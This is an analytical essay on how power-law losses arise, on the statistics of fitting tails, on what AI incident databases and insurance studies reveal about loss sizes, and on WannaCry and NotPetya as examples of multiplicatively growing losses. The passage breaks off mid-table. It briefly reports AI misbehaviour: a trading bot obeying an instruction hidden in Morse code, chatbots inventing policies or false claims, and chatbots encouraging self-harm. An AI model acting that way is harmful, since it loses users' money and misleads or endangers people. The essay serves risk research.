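# How power-law losses arise and whether harms from AI arise the same way

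## Power-law losses and why their cause matters when data are scarce

Losses of many kinds vary enormously in size, and a few events often account for most of the total. Wars, blackouts, wildfires, terrorist attacks and data breaches all show this pattern to some degree. Researchers often describe the largest losses with a power law, under which the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor each time the size grows tenfold. A power law appeals to people planning for a worst case because it gives a probability for events larger than any yet seen. But other formulas often fit the same records about as well and give very different probabilities for those events.

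*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring artificial intelligence (AI) agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), reports that incidents per unit of use appear to be getting rarer while the largest loss from a single incident appears to be growing. It warns that rare, very large losses could come to dominate the expected cost. The record of AI losses is too short to settle whether they will. Climate scientists have defined quantities to model, such as temperature and sea level, but *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk, repeats the complaint that machine learning has no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk. Another approach is to ask how power-law losses arise elsewhere and whether AI losses could arise the same way.

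### The tail exponent

Write X for the size of a loss and x_min for the size above which the rule holds. The losses have a power-law tail if, for every x above x_min,

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(-a)

The left side is the chance that a loss above x_min also exceeds x. The tail exponent is a, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. When this chance is plotted against x on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten, it forms a straight line that slopes downwards with steepness a. Quantities that behave like this have no typical size. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf’s law*, contrasts human height, where the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, with the populations of American towns, where the ratio of largest to smallest is at least 150,000.

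Under a power law with exponent a, a loss ten times larger is 10^a times rarer, whatever the starting size. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) fitted a tail with a = 0.74 to cyber incidents that struck several insured organisations at once, measuring size by the number of victims. At that exponent, an incident ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. With a = 1.38, it is about 24 times rarer. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) obtained a similar exponent, 1.4, for deaths in terrorist attacks in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*.

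Two other curves, the lognormal and the exponential, are useful for comparison with the power law. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows the normal, bell-shaped curve. In an exponential tail, the probability of exceeding a given loss halves each time that loss grows by a fixed amount. A tail that falls at least this fast is called thin, and no single event dominates the total. The table shows how many times rarer losses become with each successive tenfold increase in size, starting from the median for the lognormal and the exponential. The lognormal's natural logarithm has a standard deviation of σ = 2, the value Clauset and colleagues use in their simulations.

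| Tail | First tenfold step | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 0.74 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Power law, a = 1.38 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 4 | 12 | 39 |
| Exponential | 512 | about 10^27 | about 10^271 |

The exponential is easy to tell from the rest, but the lognormal is harder to tell from a power law. Over the first tenfold increase in loss, the lognormal falls more slowly than even the cyber power law. Losses must be more than 10,000 times the lognormal's median before they become less likely under it than under the power law with a = 1.38. In the far tail the lognormal falls faster than any power law, but few loss records reach that far.

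Under a power law, the probability density at x falls as x to the power −(a + 1), where a is the exponent for the chance of exceeding x. Many papers, including Newman's and Clauset and colleagues', print the density exponent, usually as α, so a = α − 1. The two exponents are easy to confuse. Henderson and colleagues report α = 1.74, and their formula for an event ten times larger uses 10^(-1.74), which is about 0.018 and would make such an event 55 times rarer. The answer they give, 0.183, is right, but it comes from 10^(-0.74), so the exponent printed in the formula is wrong.

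### When the average does not exist

We can divide the tail into bands, the first from x_min to 10 x_min, the next from 10 x_min to 100 x_min, and so on. Each band holds 1/10^a as many losses as the one below it, but those losses are ten times larger, so it contributes 10^(1 − a) times as much to the mean. If a is greater than 1, the contributions shrink and the mean is finite. It equals x_min · a/(a − 1), which is about 3.6 times x_min when a = 1.38. If a = 1, every band adds the same amount, and the mean is infinite because there are infinitely many bands. If a = 0.74, each band adds 1.8 times as much as the one below, so the mean is also infinite. The variance depends on squared losses, which grow a hundredfold from band to band, so the factor becomes 10^(2 − a) and the variance is infinite whenever a is 2 or less.

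Any actual list of losses has a finite average, but Newman explains that when the distribution's mean is infinite, this average does not settle and may be modest in one sample and enormous in the next. The largest of n losses also grows with n. It is typically about x_min · n^(1/a), so with ten times as many losses, the largest is about 22 times bigger when a = 0.74 and about 5 times bigger when a = 1.38. Newman's fit for wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to population, has a = 0.80. If that is right, the average size of wars in that period is a poor guide to the average in any other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that with a heavy enough tail, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium, and an insurer can no longer protect itself by spreading risk over many customers.

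Every real power law has a cutoff, a size beyond which it stops holding because something finite runs out, such as trees, people, vulnerable machines, or time. American wildfires range over six orders of magnitude, and Newman thinks a power law with an exponential cutoff could describe them. A cutoff makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on where the cutoff lies. With a = 0.74 again, the mean is about 20 times x_min if losses stop at 1,000 times x_min, and about 74 times x_min if they stop at 100,000 times x_min. A planner in this situation needs to know where the cutoff lies, and a record that has not yet reached it can't show where it is.

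### Testing for a power law

The oldest way to estimate a is to plot the losses on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line to them, but this is unreliable even with excellent data. Newman generated a million random numbers with a true a of 1.5 and fitted a line to their histogram by least squares. He got 1.26, with a stated error of only 0.02.

Clauset and colleagues set out the procedure that has since become standard. It goes like this.

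1. Choose x_min. For each candidate value, fit a power law to the losses above it and measure the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the observed one (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance). Keep the candidate with the smallest gap. Too low a threshold lets in losses that do not follow the law, and too high a threshold throws away good data.
2. Estimate a by maximum likelihood, which means taking the exponent under which the observed losses would have been most probable. For n losses above x_min the formula is a = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min). In words, a is one divided by the average logarithm of how far the losses exceed the threshold.
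3. Simulate. Generate a thousand or more artificial data sets from the fitted law, filling in the part below x_min by resampling the real losses, and fit each one afresh. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data do from theirs. Clauset and colleagues give up the power law if p is 0.1 or less. (Readers used to small p-values as good news should note that here a high one favours the hypothesis.)
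4. Compare with rivals. Fit a lognormal, an exponential or a power law with a cutoff to the same losses and take the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods. Its sign shows which curve fits better, and a second p-value shows whether the sign could be an accident of sampling.

They ran this procedure on 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed at the third step. Of the 17 that passed, they found only one truly convincing, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. Wars, terrorist attacks and blackouts all passed, but a lognormal was still a plausible alternative for each. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, the sizes of web downloads at a research laboratory.

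This matters for AI because the samples are small. The standard error of the estimated exponent is a/√n, where n counts only the losses above x_min. With 20 such losses and an estimate of a = 1, the standard error is 1/√20, or about 0.22. Two standard errors either way give a range from 0.55 to 1.45, so a loss a thousand times larger might be anywhere from 45 to 22,000 times rarer. The range also includes values above and below 1, so nobody could tell whether the mean is finite. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 400 losses above x_min.

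Even this error estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the power law is correct and the threshold x_min is known. For wars, with 70 events in the tail, it gives an error of about 0.08. Clauset and colleagues report 0.2, as one would expect once uncertainty about x_min is included. They suggest using at least about 50 tail events to estimate the exponent reliably, but they needed around 1,000 to estimate x_min well in a deliberately hard test.

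The fourth step suffers just as badly from scarce data. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of 100 or fewer from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential all passed as power laws on average. The lognormal is the hardest of these rivals to exclude because its density on logarithmic axes is a curve that steepens gradually, and the wider its spread, the slower the bend. *The invariances of power law size distributions* (2016) shows that the curve approaches a straight line in the limit of large variance. With σ = 2, the slope of the density changes by about 0.6 over a tenfold range, and 20 losses from a tail with a = 1 typically reach only about twenty times x_min, so the bend is hard to detect. Roman and Bertolotti (2022), in *A Master Equation for Power Laws*, therefore ask for a range of at least two orders of magnitude before calling a relationship a power law.

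Extrapolating from the cyber data gives a very uncertain estimate, even though Henderson and colleagues had more than 150 events. The power law passed their test of fit (p = 0.52). A lognormal and a power law with a cutoff fitted very slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. They used the pure power law because they wanted a worst case, which is a defensible choice for a bound. They expect an event 100 times larger than the biggest in their data once every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that figure across 10,000 refits to resampled data is 621 years. This spread reflects only uncertainty about the power law's parameters, and a lognormal would have given a very different estimate.

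A sample can also lack an entire kind of event. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied a method that scores how close an AI model comes to failing on each test input, then extends a line through the highest scores to forecast the worst failure in use. On real user prompts labeled "toxic", the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. One cause they identify is a type of input too rare to turn up in testing. If one prompt in a hundred million triggers a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. Fitting a better curve to the test scores would not help if the common inputs carry little information about the rare ones.

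### Reasoning from the process

Clauset and colleagues conclude that where several curves fit, one has to ask whether some mechanism favours one of them. *Powerlaw* (2013), which describes a software package for running their test, makes the same point and adds that where a process that generates lognormals is plausible, the lognormal often fits at least as well as a power law.

A quantity that grows or shrinks by random percentages has a lognormal distribution that keeps widening forever, as Kumamoto and Kamihigashi (2018) show in *Power Laws in Stochastic Processes for Social Phenomena*. If the quantity cannot fall below some minimum, or if it drops out at random moments and starts again from a fixed size, its distribution has a power-law tail in the long run. Someone who knows that the minimum exists, or that the resets happen, therefore knows something about the tail that 20 observations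 would almost certainly not have revealed.

For AI, this suggests identifying the process that produces losses in a well-documented domain, then asking whether the same process operates in AI failures and misuse and what finite limit would cut it off. Five processes are understood well enough to make this comparison worthwhile.

- In multiplicative growth, a loss compounds for as long as it runs, and the few that escape being halted early become very large.
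- In a cascade, each failure in a network causes further failures, and if the average number it causes (the branching ratio, m) is close to one, chains of almost any length can occur.
- Under preferential attachment, newcomers join what is already large with probability proportional to its size, so that a few suppliers or stores of data come to hold much of what can be lost.
- In self-organized criticality, a slowly loaded system drifts, without anyone tuning it, to a state in which disturbances of every size occur.
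- Strategic adversaries pick their targets and methods with the size of the harm in view, so the distribution of losses reflects their choices and resources.

The list is not complete. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a theory in which random fluctuations push an AI system past a critical threshold and the sudden jump produces heavy-tailed damage.

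A shortcut would be to borrow a loss distribution without asking what produced it. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes something close to this. An analyst takes the known losses of a similar activity without AI, such as mechanical picking in a warehouse, and adds a small probability of an extreme failure from a heavier tail. Until enough AI incidents accumulate, experts have to judge both that probability and how heavy the tail is, so the most important part of the estimate has the least evidence. An account of how the losses arise at least gives the experts specific claims to debate.

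This reasoning has a serious limit, because it works only from process to curve. Many processes give the same curve, which Newman reports as the conventional view. Kumamoto and Kamihigashi's catalogue, for example, lists forest fires under both self-organized criticality and "highly optimized tolerance", in which a system designed to withstand common shocks remains fragile to unusual ones. So even a perfect straight line through future AI losses would not identify its cause. Predicting the curve from the process is safer but still delicate. *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016) cites a survey by the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher for the point that minor changes to a growth process decide whether it produces a lognormal or a power law. The floor in the example above is one such change.

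A process may also be present without ever reaching the scale at which its tail matters. If AI services were connected so that each failure caused 0.2 others on average, failures would cascade, but the average chain would end after 1.25 failures, including the first, and long chains would be very rare. If each failure caused 0.99 others, the average would be 100. Estimating losses therefore requires knowing how strongly failures spread and what limits them, as well as whether they spread at all. Time can be one limit. In Roman and Bertolotti's model, a cascade grows at a constant rate, so its size can't exceed that rate multiplied by the time elapsed, and the power law holds over a wider range as the years pass. If this model applies, a young technology could show only modest losses while the process behind much larger ones was already running. That possibility needs to be checked case by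 case, and the absence of large losses so far is not evidence for it.

### What counts as one AI harm

Here, a loss counts as an AI harm if it comes from an accident, from misuse, or from the failure of many systems together. An accident is a failure in which nobody intended damage, and misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Failures of many systems together include common-mode failures, in which one fault affects many separate users at once because they share a component. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, instead sort AI risks by whether they concern a single system, the organisation operating it, or society at large. These levels do not match the causes above one to one. Theft of a model, for example, is an operational failure that may lead to misuse. For the study of tails, the cause matters more than the level. Some of the dangers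 they list, such as a gradual loss of human know-how, do not occur as separate events, so they cannot be ranked by size and have no tail exponent.

The harder choice is what to count as one event. Suppose a faulty software update costs each of 1,000 companies $1 million. Recording losses by company gives 1,000 small losses and a tail that looks thin, while recording them by cause gives a single loss of $1 billion. The choice changes the exponent even though the total loss is the same. Insurers tend to group by cause because one cause can produce losses on many policies, a danger they call accumulation risk. Henderson and colleagues also grouped by cause, using a language model to sort more than 5,000 claims into just over 150 events.

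Grouping claims into events requires judgement in borderline cases. When the researchers checked 300 grouped claims by hand, they found four errors. In one, the language model had grouped a 2023 loss to the ransomware gang BlackCat with the gang's 2024 attack on the payments firm Change Healthcare. The researchers treated the two as separate events, but an analyst who grouped claims by attacker would have combined them into one larger event. Which event is largest also depends on how size is measured. The breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit had the most victims in their data, but a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which ranked third by victims, cost the most.

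The problem is worse with AI because one model may serve millions of people. If it gives the same harmful advice in 10,000 conversations, counting by complaint gives 10,000 minor incidents, while counting by cause gives one large one. Grouping by common cause is better for anyone worried about the largest losses, because it shows how many users depend on the same model, which is what could make those losses large.

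## What AI incident records show about the size of losses

Most published counts of AI incidents come from a handful of public collections of news reports. These collections are useful for learning what goes wrong with AI and whom it hurts. But they contain very little about what each event cost, so they can't be used to fit the tail of the loss distribution.

### How the databases collect and grade events

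The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who send in news articles that editors sort into incidents. It accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so an entry need not involve a loss. In the first half of 2026, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Of the 5,866 submissions up to that point, 123 named people had sent 4,932. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July, which took its numbering to 1618.

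The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is larger and almost fully automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events. Language models then sort the events that mention AI into incidents (harm happened), hazards (harm plausibly could have happened) and unrelated news. Another model reads three leading articles on each event and assigns a type of harm and a severity. In early October 2026 the OECD listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards. Hazards made up 37% of the entries when Mengesha and colleagues examined the monitor, and a hazard has no loss to measure. The monitor also collects articles on an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed months later will probably become a second entry.

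The number of incidents therefore depends heavily on the counting rule. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third collection, kept only events in which harm had occurred, and merged the duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of events that the AIID has already collected. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method, which has two steps. A language model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. A second request, which includes the list but not the press commentary, then produces a severity rating for each of ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. The ratings run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A 4 for financial loss is not meant to equal a 4 for physical harm, so the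 ratings cannot be pooled into one measure of size.

The severity grades are also rough. Mylius's spot checks suggest that about a fifth of them differ from a human's by one or two points. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately graded ten incidents, and their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed at least that well with the grades the experts later settled on, but matching such a low score doesn't show that the models grade reliably.

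Grading errors matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few entries. Suppose a database held 1,000 incidents whose true grade was 2, 100 of grade 3, 10 of grade 4 and one of grade 5, and the grader put a tenth of each group one grade too high and a tenth one grade too low. The database would then show about 18 incidents of grade 4 and two of grade 5, nearly double the true total for those two grades.

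No one seems to have published the share of entries that give a cost or a casualty count, but the titles in Atherton's list offer a rough idea. Of the 122 incidents numbered 1471 to 1592, seven have a sum of money in the title. Only two give a number of people hurt or struck: three pupils injured in a school stabbing in Finland, and two pedestrians hit by a robotaxi in China. The underlying articles must contain more figures, but someone would have to read them and decide which figures to believe.

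### How events reach the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the report has to reach a database and fit its definition of an incident. The chances multiply, so differences between harms grow with each filter. If a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each one, it has a 53% chance of passing all six. A quiet harm with a 50% chance at each has a 1.6% chance overall.

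The press does much of this filtering. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that published incidents tend to be surprising or controversial, that volunteers submit only a small fraction of them to the AIID, and that almost all submitted reports are in English. An editor's interests also affect what gets recorded. At least 15 of Atherton's 148 new entries concern Kosovo, because he came across reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

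Even the trend is ambiguous. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, found that AIID reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

If large losses are more likely to be recorded than small ones, the tail will look heavier than it is. Suppose losses follow a power law with exponent a and, up to some size, the chance that a loss is recorded grows as its size to the power c. The density of recorded losses is then proportional to x^(−(a + 1)) · x^c, so over that range they follow a power law with exponent a − c. If each tenfold increase in size doubles the chance of being recorded, c is 0.30, and a true exponent of 1.38 appears as 1.08. An exponent of 1.08 implies a mean loss of about 14 times x_min, while the true mean is 3.6 times x_min.

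The bias could also run the other way, making the recorded tail too thin, if the costliest failures stay private. A family that loses its savings to a voice clone may talk to a local newspaper, while a company whose coding agent has destroyed something valuable has good reason to keep quiet. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had not disclosed either before the event or in its next filing. Nobody knows which bias is stronger, and a later section covers methods for handling the missing losses.

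The number of people harmed is no easier to use than the cost, because one broad news story can add more to the count than all the individual cases together. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries with two harms for 2024, and 12 entries with between 10,014 and 110,025 harms for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individual people and three were safety tests. The other three were composite stories about many users at once, and these presumably account for most of the total.

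### The losses with a known cost

The table lists losses that an AI system helped cause and that someone has put a figure on. The Air Canada and Wolf River cases come from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The AI Incident Database describes the fraud against buyers of claims on FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. The other six are in Atherton's list.

| Who lost | Sum | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
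| Air Canada | one customer's discount | Its chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour |
| A resident of Indore, India | about $2,000 | Imitated a relative's voice |
| A man in Washington | $13,000 | Imitated his daughter's voice for an extortion call |
| A woman in Guelph, Ontario | $14,000 | Faked a video of the YouTuber MrBeast |
| A man in Somerset, England | £140,000 | Faked a video of the financial journalist Martin Lewis |
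| The owner of a trading bot | $200,000 in tokens | Obeyed an instruction hidden in Morse code |
| A pensioner in Ontario | nearly $1 million | Impersonated the politician Mark Carney |
| Two buyers of FTX claims | over $5.6 million | Altered a fraudster's face on video calls |
| Wolf River Electric, a solar company | tens of millions of dollars in contracts | Google's AI search made false claims about the company |

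These sums come from press reports and legal allegations, so they are weaker evidence than paid insurance claims. Wolf River's figure, the largest, comes from its lawsuit against Google. The table leaves out the $75 million that Atherton's list links to users of one scam platform, because that money came from many separate frauds. It also leaves out the multibillion-dollar copyright cases over training data, which concern how companies built their models, and the loss at the trading firm Knight Capital, which was caused by a failure of ordinary software. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was far larger than anything in the table, but hijacking an AI tool was only one of many steps in it.

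The list shows that losses vary by at least four orders of magnitude, but it contains too few large losses to establish an exponent. The six sums in Atherton's titles run from $2,000 to $1 million. With x_min set at the smallest, the maximum-likelihood formula gives a = 0.31. Without the $2,000 case, x_min becomes $13,000 and the estimate rises to 0.51. The first estimate implies that one loss in 75 exceeds $2 billion, which is absurd for events of this sort. Using only the larger losses would make more sense, but just three of the 122 titles give a single loss of more than $100,000. At that rate, the AIID would need about 2,000 more entries to supply the 50 tail events that Clauset and colleagues recommend, which would take more than three years at its recent pace.

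A longer list would still mix different kinds of incidents. According to MIT, about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) are intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. A curve fitted to all the entries would mostly describe fraud against individuals and would be a poor guide to the losses from the failure of a model that thousands of companies share.

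### The nearest published fits

No published study seems to have fitted a distribution to the costs of real AI incidents. The closest is *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), which tested 21 openly available language models on 10,000 factual questions each. Other models scored the severity of each error from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, and human raters checked a sample. Wang fitted five distributions to each model's severity scores. The best fit was a stretched exponential for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and an exponential for four, and a pure power law was not the best fit for any model. A stretched exponential falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than any power law.

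This is weak evidence about losses. The scale stops at 4 and has only eight positive values, so Wang accepts that it cannot support claims about the far tail. There is also no agreed way to convert a score into money, and the choice of conversion can determine whether the mean loss is finite. For the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the number of errors at or above a given score falls by a factor of 10^0.655 with each extra point. If each point multiplies the damage by ten, the damage has a tail exponent of 0.66 and an infinite mean, but if each point multiplies it by three, the exponent is 1.37 and the mean is finite.

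Wang also tested whether mild failures predict severe ones. He fitted the curve to errors on easy questions and used it to forecast the number of severe errors on hard questions. The forecast was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models, and for the other 17 it was too low. The slope was about the same on both sets of questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. An insurer who extrapolated from routine use to difficult use could also forecast too few severe errors.

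*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing insurance for each task an AI agent performs according to what the agent did and for whom. Its dollar scale comes from 31 public cases. Experts reviewed 300 of its severity labels and accepted 295, but the paper says this supports the labelling and not the size of the losses. Its results are intended for comparing policies rather than as insurance rates.

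### Fewer incidents per use, larger worst cases

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure the trend. The aim was an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so the paper divides an index of incidents by an index of usage. Each index is a simple average of several series, all scaled to equal 1 in 2023.

The incident index has four parts: AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits about it, an average of OpenAI's disclosures, and an average of Anthropic's. The disclosures include banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to offset the weight of consumer use.

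By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. The researchers then recalculated the ratio with one or two series removed, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception used only the companies' own disclosures, which are mostly missing for 2023.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its index. The index has only three annual points, and it adds together harms that happened, harms that companies prevented and harms that plaintiffs allege. More press attention produces more AIID entries, and a company that spends more on detection finds more abuse. Businesses also have reason to hide their failures, and the paper suggests that underreporting may be growing as AI becomes routine. Underreporting could explain part of the decline. To explain all of it, the share of incidents that become public would have to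 have fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, which is a large drop in two years.

The choice of series also affects how steep the decline looks. AIID entries per dollar of business spending fell by 91% over the two years. In the only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation figures fell by about 12% relative to messages to ChatGPT between 2024 and 2025, as the moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold. For ordinary use, the evidence of an improvement is fairly convincing, but its size remains uncertain. The index also leaves out the size of the loss from each incident.

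The paper gives examples of severity under the heading "Signs of Thickening Tails". In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. The Wolf River lawsuit followed in 2025, then a growing number of wrongful-death suits, each of which might settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. The paper also cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos models to find unknown flaws in every major operating system, which is evidence of what misuse could do but is not itself a loss.

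A rise in the largest loss is weak evidence of a heavier tail, because the largest loss also rises when more losses are drawn from an unchanged distribution. With n losses from a power law, the chance that none exceeds x is (1 − (x / x_min)^(-a))^n. Setting this to one half and solving for x gives the median size of the largest loss. The table shows this median for 100 incidents in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, since the incident index roughly doubled each year. In the power-law columns, x_min is $10,000. The last column shows the median for an exponential distribution with a mean of $10,000.

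| Incidents in the year | Largest loss, a = 0.74 | Largest loss, a = 1.38 | Largest loss, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8.3 million | $370,000 | $50,000 |
| 200 | $21 million | $610,000 | $57,000 |
| 400 | $54 million | $1 million | $64,000 |

The danger of a single incident is the same in every row, but with a = 0.74, the worst loss of the year grows more than sixfold. The worst loss can therefore grow even while incidents per unit of usage fall, as long as the total number of incidents rises.

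The order of the records is no more informative. If every loss comes from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest. The third year has 400 of the 700 losses, so the chance that it has the largest is 400/700. The chance that the second year's largest loss exceeds the first year's is 200/300. Multiplying these gives a 38% chance that the annual record rises twice in a row, whatever the shape of the distribution. If each year had the same number of losses, the chance would be 17%.

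Sample size may not fully explain the increase from one refund to tens of millions of dollars, which is larger than any step in the table. But few businesses used such chatbots in 2022, so the Air Canada case is closer to a single draw than to the largest of many. The largest of 400 losses is typically about 60 times a single draw when a = 1.38 and about 2,000 times when a = 0.74. The examples also differ in kind, since one is a refund that an airline had to honour and another is contracts that a plaintiff says it lost.

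The paper's explanation is that people now use AI for more consequential work. This is plausible and worrying, but it need not make the tail heavier, which would mean a smaller a. If every loss became ten times larger, x_min would rise tenfold and a would stay the same. Insurers would need more capital, but losses ten times the new typical size would be no more common than losses ten times the old typical size had been. Showing that a had fallen, say from 1.4 to 1.1, would require roughly 140 losses with cost estimates above x_min in each of the two periods.

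## Computer worms and losses that multiply until stopped

Computer worms are the clearest example of losses that grow multiplicatively. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file, and every machine it infects helps to infect others. In 2017, two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did billions of dollars of damage. Some of the people who fought them later described in detail how fast they spread and what stopped them.

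### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. It got in through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using an attack called EternalBlue that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Each infected machine searched both its own network and random internet addresses for others to infect (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022, *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*).

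The WannaCry outbreak began at about 8 am UTC on 12 May, according to MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a blog post by the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins. He came back from lunch at about 2:30 pm, obtained a copy of the worm and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain to count infections, as he had done with thousands of others. The worm quit whenever the domain answered, so registering it stopped WannaCry worldwide. Hutchins did not learn this until the evening.

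By then the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand machines, according to an estimate in *WannaCry* (2017), a report by Kryptos Logic, the company that ran the domain. If WannaCry started on one machine and reached 200,000 that afternoon, it doubled every 20 to 30 minutes. If the attackers launched it from many machines at once, it doubled more slowly. At 25 minutes per doubling, two more hours would have multiplied the total by about 28, provided enough vulnerable machines remained. Kryptos Logic thinks the worm could have infected tens of millions of machines without the domain.

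Estimates of the cost are very rough. Chernikova and colleagues give a range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, while Connecticut College's *The Attack* puts it at $4 billion to $8 billion. *The Attack* also reports that British hospitals cancelled 19,494 appointments.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian, hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for filing taxes. It displayed a ransom demand but had no working way to restore the files. It also stole passwords, which let it spread to machines patched against EternalBlue.

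Inside a company, NotPetya spread far faster than WannaCry. At the drug maker Merck, it infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds, 20,000 in five minutes and over 40,000 in the end, according to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling on the firm's insurance claim. If it started from one machine, the number infected doubled about every seven seconds for the first minute and a half, then took three and a half minutes to double again.

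Some slowing is inevitable because the worm runs out of new machines. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) applies a standard model to worms that scan at random. In this model, the infected share i grows at the rate βi(1 − i), where β measures how quickly one infected machine finds others. Growth is exponential while i is small and slows toward zero as i approaches 1. With 40,000 machines in all, though, NotPetya would go from 10,000 to 20,000 infected machines in about ten seconds under this model. The model assumes that every machine can contact every other, but parts of Merck's network were probably harder to reach.

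At the shipping company Maersk, the worm infected 55,000 office computers and 7,000 servers in seven minutes, then "basically ran out of things to infect", as its technology chief, Adam Banks, put it in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*. Banks ordered the whole network shut down after his operations centre reported odd behaviour, but the shutdown took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO*.

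Published figures for Maersk's loss have grown over time. Fortune (2018) reported that replacing computers cost up to $300 million. Later, Banks put lost revenue at $350 million, and in 2025 gave a figure of $700 million for the attack and recovery, excluding lost revenue. Banks's two figures together exceed $1 billion. SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* reports that Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, and Elgan (2024) puts the worldwide total at roughly $10 billion.

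### Why random stopping gives a power law

Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, showed that exponential growth stopped at random times produces a power law. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) traces early versions of the idea to 1925.

1. A loss starts at size x_0 and grows at rate g, so after time t its size is x_0 · e^(gt). It reaches size x at time t = ln(x / x_0) / g.
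2. Something may halt the loss at any moment, and the chance per unit of time is a constant s, however long the loss has been running. The chance that it is still running at time t is then e^(−st).
3. The final loss exceeds x only if the loss is still running when it reaches x. Putting the time from step 1 into the formula from step 2 gives P(X > x) = (x / x_0)^(−s/g).

This is the power law defined earlier, with x_min equal to the starting size and tail exponent a = s/g. Newman describes it as a combination of two exponentials. The size of a loss grows exponentially with time, while the chance that the growth lasts that long falls exponentially. The ratio of the two rates determines how rare large losses are.

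Suppose a loss doubles every two hours. Then g is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per hour. If the mean time to a stop is four hours, s is 0.25 per hour and a is 0.72. A loss takes almost 20 hours to grow a thousandfold, and about 1 in 146 losses keeps growing that long. The table shows the results for faster and slower responses.

| Mean time to a stop | a | Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the start | Mean final size |
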